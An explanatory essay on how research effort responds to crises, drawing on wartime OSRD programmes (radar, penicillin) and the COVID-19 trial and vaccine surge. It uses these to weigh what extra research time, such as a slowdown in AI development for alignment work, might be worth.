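# How research responds to crises, and what extra research time on a new risk is worth

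## What do responsiveness and extra research time mean?

When a new danger appears, scientists switch to it from other subjects, and governments, companies and foundations fund the work. Economists and historians have studied how many scientists switch, how soon, and how good their work is, in cases from the Second World War to COVID-19. A society can sometimes gain time before a danger arrives. For example, astronomers can spot an asteroid earlier, a quarantine can slow an epidemic, and a government can hold back a technology. The value of this extra time depends largely on the research people do in it, so these studies can help a society decide whether to seek it.

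In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI developers, including his own company Anthropic, to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He wrote that if this gained "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and researchers used the time for AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend), the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he still wanted a slowdown and still opposed a pause. Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk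 very small would take many years of slowdown.

The two men disagree about what such a year is worth, partly because they disagree about how hard the problem is. The value of the year also depends on how much research fits into it, who does that research, and how much the next piece of research adds to what scientists already know.

### The basic terms

An *emerging risk* is a danger that is new or only foreseen, and on which scientists have so far done little research. The virus that causes COVID-19 was one in January 2020. IRGC's *emerging risk*, a page from the International Risk Governance Council, also counts a familiar risk that appears in an unfamiliar context, such as a tropical disease that reaches a country whose doctors have never treated it. ISO's *Risk management* (2023), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, emphasizes ignorance. It describes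 emerging risks as new risks on which data are insufficient and decision-makers lack verifiable knowledge. Research can reduce that ignorance, but its value is hard to estimate beforehand because someone who doesn't know the size of a danger can't know the size of a reduction in it.

*Research responsiveness* is how much, and how quickly, research effort moves to a problem when the problem becomes more important. If deaths from a disease double and the number of researchers working on it rises by a tenth within a month, the response is fast but small. If the number of researchers instead triples over fifteen years, the response is large but quite possibly too late to be useful. Economists can express the size of a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in effort divided by the percentage change in importance, which is 0.1 in the first example. This is easy to calculate for a disease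 in a country that registers deaths. For a danger that people only foresee, there is no agreed measure of importance, so any claim that science has responded well or badly to it includes a judgement about how important the danger was.

A *surge* is a rapid rise in the people and money working on one problem during a crisis. In a classic example from *Crisis Innovation* (2022), by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran American wartime research, grew from a nucleus of eight people in 1940 to a staff of 1,500. Work in a surge is hurried, and James Conant, one of the leaders of the wartime effort, observed that research in a crisis has to draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". A surge brings in more people to apply existing knowledge, so it starts from a poor position if the basic knowledge is missing.

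Comparing a surge with a gain in time requires a common unit, such as the *researcher-year*, which is one researcher working for one year. In official statistics, the same idea is called "full-time equivalent". UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to how the UN agency counts researchers, takes its definition from the Frascati Manual, a handbook of research statistics. Full-time equivalent is the hours a person actually spends on research in a period divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. Ten lecturers who each spend a tenth of their working time on earthquake research therefore supply a total of one researcher-year each year.

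The *marginal value* of effort or time is the benefit of one more unit, given what researchers have already done. For example, the first laboratory to read the genome of a new virus gives every other laboratory something to work with, but the hundredth to read the genome of the same strain adds almost nothing. This is called *diminishing returns*, which means that each further unit adds less than the one before. People often confuse marginal value with average value, and the mistake can be large. If 400 researcher-years of work have cut the chance of a disaster from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, each researcher-year removed an eighth of a percentage point on average. We can't tell from that average how much the 401st would remove. It may be far less, because the easy discoveries have been made, or more, because the first 400 built the tools.

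A *lower bound* is a figure that the true value equals or exceeds. If a museum that gives no refunds has sold 900 tickets by noon, then 900 is a lower bound on its sales for the day, because afternoon visitors can only add to the count.

### Time, headcount and redirection

People who say a problem needs "more research" may mean that the world should have more time to work on it, that the world should have more researchers, or that existing researchers should switch to it from other subjects. These are different, even if they produce the same number of researcher-years.

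Suppose a danger will arrive in four years and 100 researchers work on it full time. If nothing changes, they will put in 400 researcher-years before it arrives. Several changes could raise that total to 500.

| Change | Researchers on the danger | Years until it arrives | Researcher-years on the danger | Researcher-years that other subjects lose in the first four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4 | 400 | 0 |
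| One more year | 100 | 5 | 500 | 0 |
| 25 newly trained researchers from the start | 125 | 4 | 500 | 0 |
| 25 researchers from other subjects from the start | 125 | 4 | 500 | 100 |

Whether the three versions of 500 are equally good depends on how the work divides. If it consists of 500 independent tests that each take one person a year, 125 people finish in four years and 100 people finish in five, so those two versions are equally good. But suppose the work has five stages of a year each, and each stage needs the results of the one before. The field with five years finishes. The field with 125 people is one stage short when the danger arrives, and would be even if it had 1,000 people.

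Both cases follow from one rule. If $W$ is the total work in researcher-years, $N$ is the number of researchers, and $s$ is the length in years of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, the work takes at least $\max(W/N,\ s)$ years. Adding researchers reduces $W/N$ but not $s$. Extra time helps with both, but one extra year may be far too little. If the danger requires 1,000 separate tests that each take one researcher-year, the 100 researchers would complete only half of them in five years, while 250 researchers would complete them all in four.

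*Serial work* is a long chain of steps that must be done in order. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must go up before the next can start. He counted it as a reason to begin research early, since adding people later to work in parallel may bring diminishing returns. He was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead of a danger the research would have to start. The same uncertainty applies to the example above, which assumes a five-stage chain. Real research problems mix serial and parallel work, and scientists often learn how long the chain is only by working through it.

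$\max(W/N,\ s)$ is a lower bound because it leaves out the time lost to training recruits. New researchers have to learn the subject, and existing researchers have to teach them. If each of the 25 newcomers works at half strength in the first year and takes up a fifth of a colleague's time, the field loses 17.5 of its 500 researcher-years. These rates are invented. The loss is modest if the recruits join at the start, but if they joined in the last year, it would cancel most of their contribution.

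Redirection also displaces other research, as the last column of the table shows. The 25 researchers who move leave 100 researcher-years of other work undone, on malaria or crop disease, for example. They may also be worse at the new subject than at the old one. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further a researcher moves from earlier subjects. Such a move is called a *pivot*, and the fall in impact is the *pivot penalty*.

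Training a scientist takes years, so nearly everyone who joins a field within months of an alarm comes from another field. In a short crisis, adding researchers to a field is therefore almost the same as redirecting them from others. Building up the field more slowly through students doesn't fully avoid the difficulty of changing fields. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), applicants who change discipline already face a penalty at admission to doctoral programmes.

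Extra calendar time can help in ways that extra staff can't. During the fifth year the rest of science continues, and the 100 researchers may get a better instrument or a useful theorem from people who have never heard of their problem. Slow experiments can finish, and critics can find mistakes in the results of year three. A count of researcher-years leaves out these benefits, so 100 researcher-years that come as time may be worth more than 100 that come as staff. But a society that delays a technology also delays its benefits, as Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, acknowledges. There is no such loss when an asteroid turns out to be a year further off. The value of extra research time is the gain from the research, and deciding whether a delay is worthwhile means weighing that gain against what is lost by waiting.

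### How to measure research effort

The example assumed that the number of researchers was known to be 100. The number working on an emerging risk is rarely known, so people who study the subject have to rely on whatever records exist.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) treats headcount and full-time equivalents as separate statistics. The two can differ a good deal when a subject is new and most of its researchers work on it part time. A professor who spends one day a week on it counts as one head but a fifth of a full-time equivalent. The manual also distinguishes an organisation's employees from outsiders who contribute to its research. For example, counting only the wartime agency's 1,500 staff would miss most of the scientists, because the staff chose problems and handed out contracts, while the universities and firms that held the contracts did most of the research.

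National statistics also have gaps. UNESCO notes that surveys of researchers are expensive, that many developing countries don't run them regularly, and that some countries leave out businesses. Where figures are missing, its statisticians estimate regional totals using data from other years, then headcounts, and failing that the regional average. The statistics classify researchers by employer, field of science, sex and age, but not by the risk they work on, so there is no official count of the people who study, for instance, engineered pandemics. Counting them would require going through laboratories and staff lists and making many debatable judgments about whom to include.

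Grants are easier to find, since public funders publish them, and they show early on where money is going. But they record planned research. A grant awarded in one year may pay for work over the next five, and grant data leave out what companies spend on their own laboratories. Doubling the budget also buys less than twice the research if competition for staff and equipment pushes up salaries and prices.

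Registers of clinical trials measure research more directly, at least in medicine, but simply counting trials gives one with 40 patients the same weight as one with 40,000. Twenty trials of one drug, each too small to give a clear answer, also count as twenty times the effort of a single large trial that would have given a clear answer.

An advantage of using patents to measure research is that applicants must claim something new and useful. But much valuable research never leads to a patent, particularly basic science and anything a firm prefers to keep secret. In a crisis, public patent records can stop reflecting research activity altogether. During the Second World War, the US government could order inventors to keep their applications secret. Gross and Sampat report that at the height of the war, these orders covered more than half of the patents in fields such as radar, atomic energy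 and cryptography, and in some cases 90 per cent. The public record at the time would therefore have shown a drop in activity in some of the country's busiest research fields.

Papers are the measure that researchers use most, because databases hold millions of them with dates, authors and subjects. They are good for tracking how quickly research responds and for seeing who has changed subject. But papers lag behind the work, and counting them misses research that companies don't publish. Once a subject attracts money and attention, authors also have a reason to put its name in the title of a study that was already under way, so a rise in the count may be partly due to relabelling.

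The most serious problem with counting papers is that it doesn't measure solutions. A report of a vaccine that works and an opinion piece about vaccines each add one to the total. A field can publish 10,000 papers on a disease without finding a treatment, and some problems take only three papers to solve. Citations help a little, since they show which papers other scientists found useful, but scientists also cite work that later turns out to be wrong. Finding out whether a danger has shrunk requires looking at the danger itself, such as whether patients survive or a levee holds. That isn't possible for a danger that hasn't arrived yet, so people fall back on counting effort.

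All these measures count effort at one moment, and the example assumed that the number of researchers stayed at 100. Real fields may grow as a danger approaches, in which case an extra year would go to a much larger field than today's. An estimate based on today's effort could then understate the value of extra time, unless diminishing returns and the difficulty of changing subject offset the difference.

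## How was science mobilised in the Second World War?

In the year to June 1941, the predecessor of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) committed $6.2 million to wartime research. Two years later OSRD committed $142.5 million, 23 times as much. Gross and Sampat have studied how OSRD used the money. They rely partly on histories by people who worked there, and they warn that some of those people also argued for particular science policies after the war.

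### How OSRD worked

In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, a group of American scientists feared that their country would be drawn into the war with hardly any modern weapons. Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at MIT, took a proposal to President Roosevelt, who created the National Defense Research Committee on 27 June. At first its eight members were its entire staff. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the committee decided to pay universities and firms to do the research instead of doing it itself. This was radical because, outside agriculture, the federal government had paid for very little research beyond its own laboratories.

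The committee started more than 200 contracts in its first year. But its job ended once it had shown that a weapon was practicable, and it didn't cover medicine. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt made the committee part of a larger agency, OSRD, which could also pay for development and had its own Committee on Medical Research. OSRD had 1,500 staff at its peak, only 850 of them full-time paid employees, while tens of thousands of scientists worked on its contracts.

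By the middle of 1946 OSRD had spent $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Gross and Sampat count over 2,500 contracts, though in a later blog post they put the number at over 2,200. A little under 5 per cent of the money went to medical research.

The agency set most of its rules to save time. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities' staff and equipment, and it gave work to those that needed to add the least. It could review a project within a week. Contractors usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. A typical contract ran for six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. The contract stated the problem and a date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. This emphasis on speed concentrated the funding, with 23 per cent going to MIT and 17 per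 cent to the California Institute of Technology. OSRD's leaders expected criticism for this but went ahead.

They also had to make it worthwhile for universities and firms to lend their best people. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, report that OSRD paid overheads, the general running costs of an institution, at a rate of 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the committee decide who would own any invention. Several firms refused to sign, since the government could license inventions based on their years of expertise to competitors. After long negotiations, OSRD gave most industrial contractors the first right to patent what they invented, and the government took a free licence for military use. The government kept ownership where it had paid for most of the equipment and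 training, as at MIT, and in most medical contracts.

OSRD also helped bring inventions from the laboratory into use. One of its offices found manufacturers for trial batches, which could be a single radar set or thousands of rockets. When soldiers tested new devices on their own, they often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists to the front with the equipment. Military liaison officers in each division helped arrange the tests and the move into production.

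This involvement in production let OSRD shorten some sequences of work by starting one step before the previous one had given its results. In May 1942 there were five promising ways to make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, and OSRD's scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had been shown to work. Not waiting meant doing some work on methods they later dropped, and they had given up on two of the five by about the middle of 1943. This approach only works when people know roughly what the next step will be.

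### Radar

Radar finds distant aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. Physicists understood the principle well before the war, and American military laboratories had experimented with it. But at the very high frequencies OSRD wanted, the equipment was still too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. This device, which produces powerful microwaves, solved much of the problem.

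OSRD's predecessor set up a laboratory at MIT and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. It started work on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists, several months before MIT had a final contract. By January the scientists were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. By 1943 the core technology was advanced enough that much of the work moved to engineering, production and deployment.

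Radar was harder to manufacture than expected, because very few companies had experience with it and those were busy with other war work. The scientists had thought they could hand a working model to a factory. Instead, manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device, and the laboratory's researchers went with it to the factory. By the end of the war the Radiation Laboratory had grown to nearly 4,000 people and had supported work on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar, more than five times OSRD's entire research spending.

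Someone suggested dividing the laboratory among several universities because it was getting too big. The committee refused, since it thought a split would make the work less efficient and harder to keep secret. The parts of a radar system have to work together, and the researchers improved them through repeated testing. The laboratory could probably still use so many people because ships, planes and ground forces all needed different radar sets.

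### Penicillin

In 1929 Alexander Fleming reported that a mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later a group at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the substance, penicillin, but couldn't make enough for proper trials in patients. British drug companies couldn't help in the middle of a war, so in 1941 Florey went to the United States.

A Department of Agriculture laboratory with experience of growing moulds worked on getting more penicillin from them. OSRD's medical committee persuaded Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, all reluctant at first, to work on production. The companies paid for this themselves. The committee passed information between them, helped them get exemptions from competition law and organised clinical trials, which produced reports on more than 10,000 patients. Another agency, the War Production Board, then helped about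 20 firms build large plants.

Output grew enormously. Treating one patient took about a million units, so dividing the output figures in Gross and Sampat by a million gives roughly the number of patients that could be treated.

| Date | Units of penicillin produced per month | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
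| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

The cost of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 to under $1. It took about three years from Florey's visit to supply the armed forces, and about four before there was plenty for civilians too. Much of this success was in manufacturing, and it's hard to say how much credit OSRD deserves, since the firms and the War Production Board did most of the scaling up.

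OSRD at first expected penicillin to be made synthetically, from chemicals, rather than grown from mould. Alongside the work on moulds, it organised nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to find a way to do this. Some of the scientists promised results within months, but they found no practical method during the war, and OSRD closed the programme once there was enough natural penicillin. The programme may have delayed the natural drug, because a firm that built a fermentation plant could lose its investment if synthetic penicillin succeeded.

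### How much depended on knowledge from before the war?

Conant meant his remark about "the basic knowledge at hand" to explain why OSRD concentrated on applied research. He thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, because once one begins there is too little time to wait for discoveries. Radar mostly supports his view. The physics was old, and the surge added better components, many kinds of radar set and a way to manufacture them. But the magnetron was a recent British development, and the Radiation Laboratory still did some fundamental research.

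Penicillin is a better test, because the same agency pursued both natural and synthetic production of the drug at the same time. Those who worked on natural penicillin already knew which mould made it, that it stopped bacteria and how to purify it. They needed a way to make it in bulk, and Pfizer had long experience of producing citric acid by fermentation. The chemists who tried to synthesise it didn't know the structure of the molecule. So the surge succeeded with natural penicillin, where the problem was mainly production, but failed with synthesis, which lacked some basic chemistry. This is only one comparison, and historians also attribute the failure to poor exchange of information between the British and American teams and a shortage of penicillin to study.

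The search for a malaria drug supports the same conclusion, though. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals, but in the end the troops took atabrine, a German drug already on sale before the war. The search did identify chloroquine, which came too late for the war but later became a very important treatment.

The atomic bomb fits Conant's remark less well. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission only in the 1930s, and in 1940 OSRD's predecessor was still paying for measurements of its basic constants. A team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. A surge can therefore produce basic knowledge, at least when the scientists know what they need to find out and the possible benefit justifies the risk. Conant's remark describes what usually happens, but I would not treat it as a law.

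The development of penicillin also illustrates the value of research time. The wartime effort took about four years, but it followed twelve years in which only a few people had worked on the drug. If the Oxford group had purified it three years later and everything else had taken as long, the armed forces would have had no large supply before the war ended, however many factories the United States had built.

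### What the research led to after the war

Some of the largest benefits came after 1945. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions that OSRD funded to study what later happened in the places where they were made. The wartime work set off the growth of technology clusters, including Boston and Silicon Valley, with more high-tech start-ups and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Later government money doesn't seem to explain this, because the effects were no larger in places that went on to produce more government-funded patents. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because inventors and firms benefited from being near one another. The effect of the wartime work is hard to isolate, because OSRD deliberately chose the strongest institutions, and some of those places might have grown faster than others without its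 funding.

The evidence on medicine is more detailed. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, a working paper by Gross and Sampat (2025), uses 590 medical contracts and about 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 to compare the growth of subjects with and without a wartime contract. Among subjects with contracts, those with few papers before the war gained most. They had grown little before 1940, but afterwards their annual output of papers was 50 to 100 per cent higher relative to subjects without contracts, and it was still higher in 1970. Well-established subjects also grew quickly during the war, but by 1970 they had fallen back to about their 1940 level.

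The same study examined 1,010 drugs introduced in the United States between 1940 and 1975. In the 1950s, the types of drug that the medical committee had supported produced one or two more new drugs a year than other types. Firms that had taken part in the wartime programmes were, at the peak, 25 percentage points more likely than other drug firms to introduce a new drug in a given year. Pfizer, for instance, used what it had learned from penicillin to become a leading drug developer. Antibiotics alone don't account for these differences. These gains followed from a programme that cost about $400 million in today's money.

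Gross and Sampat give several reasons to doubt that the committee just picked subjects that were about to take off anyway. They say it chose subjects for military reasons, and that most showed no unusual growth beforehand, although drug research did. They also found little sign of a similar effect after the First World War, when the government had no such programme, and their results held up when they allowed for later federal funding. The comparison can still overstate the total gain, because if researchers left one subject to work on another, the gap between the two grows by more than science as a whole has gained. This is a serious concern for the war years and probably a smaller one for the 1960s.

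These later benefits are a reason to value crisis research more highly, but not all of them count towards the value of extra time before a danger arrives. For example, chloroquine has helped a great many people since 1945, but it came too late to help the soldiers who needed it in 1943.

### What the mobilisation cost

By October 1941, OSRD's research had involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. These scientists had been working on other things. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes Conant as saying that advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended" during the war. Firms also took their best researchers off company projects.

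Nobody seems to know how much the wartime suspension of basic research harmed neglected fields, and Gross and Sampat list this as an open question in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*. The harm is difficult to measure because missed discoveries leave no record. Scientists probably made some of them only a few years later. But if the response to a crisis relies on basic research from the decade before, a long suspension also weakens the response to the next crisis. The United States could accept that risk because losing the war would have been worse.

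The secrecy orders on wartime inventions also had drawbacks, since an inventor got no patent until the government lifted the order. Gross and Sampat summarise a study by Gross, which found that affected firms that didn't supply the government moved away from patenting in the fields the orders covered. The orders also kept inventions off the market and made it harder for others to build on them, but they did keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. Within OSRD, too, divisions told each other only what the work required.

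### How far the example applies elsewhere

OSRD had one kind of customer, the armed forces, mainly American but also Allied. They could say what they needed, test what was developed and order it in huge quantities. Most dangers have no such customer. Gross and Sampat point out in their blog post that the response to climate change or a pandemic depends on many firms and individuals, who have different needs and may not want the solution. OSRD also had an almost unlimited budget, a director with access to the President and scientists whose friends and relatives were fighting. Because it was new, it had few procedures to slow it down.

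People who want a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project, the Army's effort to build the atomic bomb. The American vaccine programme of 2020 took it as a model. Gross and Sampat think the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to most problems because it had a single goal and a single government customer. It also took over OSRD's fission research in May 1943, when scientists already understood the basic physics and pilot plants were running, so most of what remained was engineering and production. OSRD worked on dozens of urgent problems at once, from explosives to frostbite, and had to decide which should get the best scientists. Gross and Sampat think OSRD is a closer match for a crisis such as a pandemic, which raises many research questions at the same time.

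Even so, OSRD is one case, and people remember it because the Allies won and much of its work succeeded. Gross and Sampat ask whether there are examples of crisis research programmes that failed. Without a good list of failures, we can learn from the wartime record what a research surge can achieve under favourable conditions, but not how often one works.

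## How fast did research turn to COVID-19, and how good was it?

We have a fuller record of failed research from the pandemic than from the war. Researchers usually register a clinical trial before they know its result, so we can count the projects that failed as well as the ones that worked.

### The size of the surge

The first papers on COVID-19 appeared in January 2020. By May they made up 4.5 per cent of all new scientific papers, according to *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2021), a draft of the study of pivots by Hill, Yin and colleagues. Every field turned to COVID-19 to some extent, the health sciences most. Researchers in economics, education and law also wrote a good deal about the disease, since they could study the effects of lockdowns and school closures.

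A much larger share of drug research turned to COVID-19. *What Drives Innovation?* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) tracked new trials on the main American register. About 13 per cent were on COVID-19 in March 2020, close to half in April, and about a quarter by December. In Europe the April figure was as high as 75 per cent. These shares are consistent with the 4.5 per cent because most scientists never run a drug trial. A preprint described in infoDOCKET's *Research Pivots During The Pandemic* (2020) fits both findings. In two other databases, PubMed and the Web of Science, it found a massive increase in COVID-19 papers, though these were still a small proportion of all science.

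The totals also depend on how papers and trials are counted. The first version of the pivot study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021), found 95,500 papers with a COVID-19 term in the title or abstract. *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists*, an article in Kellogg Insight, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, gives 89,000 for the same project, probably from an earlier draft. The researchers analysed only papers with at least five references, which excludes many editorials and commentaries, so a database that includes those will show a larger surge. Counts of trials differ more. Agarwal and Gaule count 1,433 in 2020, including only trials that started that year and belonged to the three phases that test a new treatment. Another database, COVID-evidence, listed 2,814 randomised trials by February 2021, a figure that covers all registered trials,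 including those that never enrolled a patient.

Most people who wrote COVID-19 papers were new to the subject. Hill and colleagues looked at the older work that these papers cited, and found that 67 per cent of COVID-19 authors had co-written none of it. A scientist with no such earlier work had only a 4.8 per cent chance of writing about COVID-19 in 2020, against 50.1 per cent for the scientists with the most. But 87 per cent of all publishing scientists had none, so the few who joined still outnumbered the specialists. The measure is rough, since an expert on hospital ventilation whose papers nobody happened to cite would count as a newcomer. Still, if half of the closest specialists had joined within a year, most further growth had to come from people in more distant subjects, who faced the pivot penalty.

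Researchers who wrote about COVID-19 worked in teams 28 per cent larger than was normal in their fields, often with new colleagues. They were also older and more successful than average. Younger researchers took part less, which Hill and colleagues think was a loss to science.

Many scientists began publishing on COVID-19 before they received grants to study it. The two main public funders of American science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), issued most of their COVID-19 grants between late spring and early autumn of 2020. Among the recipients who published on COVID-19 that year, 59 per cent of those with NIH grants and 32 per cent of those with NSF grants had done so before receiving the grant. COVID-19 papers were also less likely than others to acknowledge any grant. The researchers presumably still had salaries and computers, so the early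 response depended on their having some freedom to set aside other work. According to Kellogg Insight, the economists Pierre Azoulay and Benjamin Jones urged governments in 2020 to release money within a week of an application. OSRD's predecessor could review a project within a week in 1940.

### Why was the response so large?

Agarwal and Gaule asked how many trials one would expect for a disease as deadly as COVID-19. They started with 75 other diseases and compared the size of each one's market with the research on it. For the market they used the deaths a disease causes in each country, weighted by national income per person, because drug companies earn more where patients are richer. For research they used the average number of new trials a year from 2015 to 2019. The relationship was roughly

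$$\ln z = a + 0.43 \ln Y$$

where $z$ is the number of trials, $Y$ is the size of the market and $a$ is a constant. The elasticity is 0.43, so a disease with twice the market gets only about 35 per cent more trials.

To estimate the market size for COVID-19, they assumed that without lockdowns and similar measures, 70 per cent of the world would catch the virus and 0.5 per cent of those infected would die, or about 27 million people. For a disease of that size, the formula predicts 150 trials. The actual number was 1,433, nearly ten times as many.

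How far research exceeded the prediction depends heavily on the assumptions. When Agarwal and Gaule varied the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.6 and the death rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, they found 4 to 26 times as many trials as predicted. An earlier version of *What Drives Innovation?* gave 7 to 20 times, which is about what the published figures show if the elasticity stays at 0.43 and only the death rate varies. None of these figures account for the harm done by lockdowns. Governments badly wanted to end lockdowns, so part of the extra research may have been an ordinary response to that need.

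Agarwal and Gaule credit the research response to public institutions, motives other than profit, and early-stage government support. Universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70 per cent of the COVID-19 trials, and were ten percentage points more likely to run one than private firms of similar size and experience. But they had already run about 60 per cent of all trials in 2019, so their share rose only modestly. The case for motives other than profit is stronger, since companies raced to make vaccines even though the American government bought them at below the market price.

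Another possible reason is that the disease was new. Researchers hadn't already used up the promising ideas, and a new drug had no existing ones to compete with. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't test this explanation because they had no other new disease of similar size for comparison. If novelty is the main reason, other emerging risks might also attract a large response, but the COVID-19 experience would be of little help in expanding research on heart disease.

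### How vaccine makers saved time

China published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. Until then, the fastest development of a vaccine had taken four years, for mumps in the 1960s. American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, eleven months after the sequence appeared, and Moderna's a week later.

A vaccine developer normally starts with tests in the laboratory and in animals. A phase 1 trial then checks safety and doses in a few dozen people, phase 2 extends this to hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands or tens of thousands. Much of the time is spent waiting, because the company usually wants the results of one phase before paying for the next, and it puts off large-scale production until it is fairly sure of having something to sell.

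Moderna could begin phase 1 on 16 March because researchers had already done years of work on coronaviruses and mRNA. In May the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of its health and defence departments that spent more than $10 billion on vaccines and treatments. It saved time partly by letting trial phases overlap. Moderna started phase 2 in late May and phase 3 on 27 July, while its first volunteers were still under observation. Pfizer and BioNTech, who paid for their own trials, ran phases 2 and 3 as a single study. A late finding from the early volunteers could have made an expensive trial useless. The regulator still required results from the large trial.

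The programme also backed six vaccines at once, two for each of three technologies. Regulators authorised two of the six in 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak response in older people, and the United States never authorised AstraZeneca's. If the government had backed only Sanofi and GSK, two large and experienced companies, Americans would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

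Companies also made doses while phase 3 was still running. The government paid for much of the factory equipment and ordered hundreds of millions of doses, knowing that it might have to throw them away. Pfizer, again the exception, took no federal money for development, and its $1.95 billion order depended on authorisation, so the company carried the risk itself. Its vaccine was the first that Americans received, and the programme had contributed relatively little to it apart from guaranteeing a buyer.

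These methods worked because some steps that seemed to have to happen in sequence could overlap. A company can build a factory before it sees the trial results if someone else will bear the loss should the vaccine fail. OSRD did much the same when it proposed pilot plants for five ways of making bomb material. In the formula from the first section, these methods shortened the chain $s$.

Some steps had to happen one after another, however much anyone spent. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines needed three or four weeks between doses. The regulator then wanted at least half of the volunteers to be observed for two months after the second dose. Together these waits took up almost three of the four and a half months between the start of phase 3 and the first authorisation.

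Money could shorten the wait for infections, but only to a degree. To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers must wait until enough volunteers have fallen ill. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases, and 1 in 200 people given a placebo catches the disease each month. With 15,000 people on the placebo, there would be 75 cases a month and the trial would take two months. With 1,500 people, it would take twenty months. A bigger budget can pay for more volunteers, but the wait also depends on how fast the virus is spreading. The American trials finished quickly partly because infections rose sharply in the autumn.

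Manufacturing also had limits. Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had supplied well under a third of them by the end of that month. Equipment, raw materials and trained staff were scarce, and each batch needed quality checks.

It is hard to say how much time Operation Warp Speed saved. Agarwal and Gaule studied 222 vaccine candidates and found that American and Chinese ones entered preclinical testing about two months sooner than the rest. They suggest early government support as a possible reason. But this was the only outcome they measured in months, and it comes before any trial in people, so the comparison can't show what the overlapping phases or the early factories achieved. China was also fast without being part of the programme.

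### Why most treatment trials gave no answer

Research on treatments went much worse. Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the American drug regulator, oversaw treatments for Operation Warp Speed. In Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*, she estimated that only about 6 per cent of trial arms, the groups of patients who receive the same treatment, would produce data that doctors could act on. RAPS, a society for drug regulation professionals, reported her estimate for whole trials as about 5 per cent. In a review published in 2021, she and her colleague Kevin Bugin examined more than 2,000 trials and reached a similar figure.

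Many of the trials didn't randomly assign patients to receive the drug. If doctors give a drug to their healthier patients, those patients will do better even if the drug does nothing. Many trials were also too small. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculated how many patients a trial needs in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths.

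| Share of patients who die without the drug | Patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2,005 |
| 20 per cent | 906 |
| 30 per cent | 540 |
| 40 per cent | 356 |
| 50 per cent | 247 |

The median randomised COVID-19 trial registered by 3 April 2020 planned to enrol 134 patients. A trial of that size is too small to reliably detect a moderate reduction in deaths, even when half the patients die.

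Many of these trials also tested the same few drugs. By June 2020, 132 of the 562 randomised trials on the American register were testing chloroquine or its relatives, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. Some repetition is useful, because a single trial can be wrong. But Azoulay and Jones made a good argument for variety. If a government funds 10,000 projects that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least five will succeed. This calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which trials of the same drug don't, because they will all fail if the drug doesn't work.

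The small trials also hindered each other. Woodcock described "starvation in the midst of plenty", with the big medical centres competing for patients while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join. A survey discussed in *External control arms* followed up 516 randomised trials registered in the first 100 days of the pandemic. By October 2020, about 10 per cent had published results, and about 30 per cent had never started or had stopped. Some stopped because local cases had fallen, which would have been less likely to stop a trial spread across many cities.

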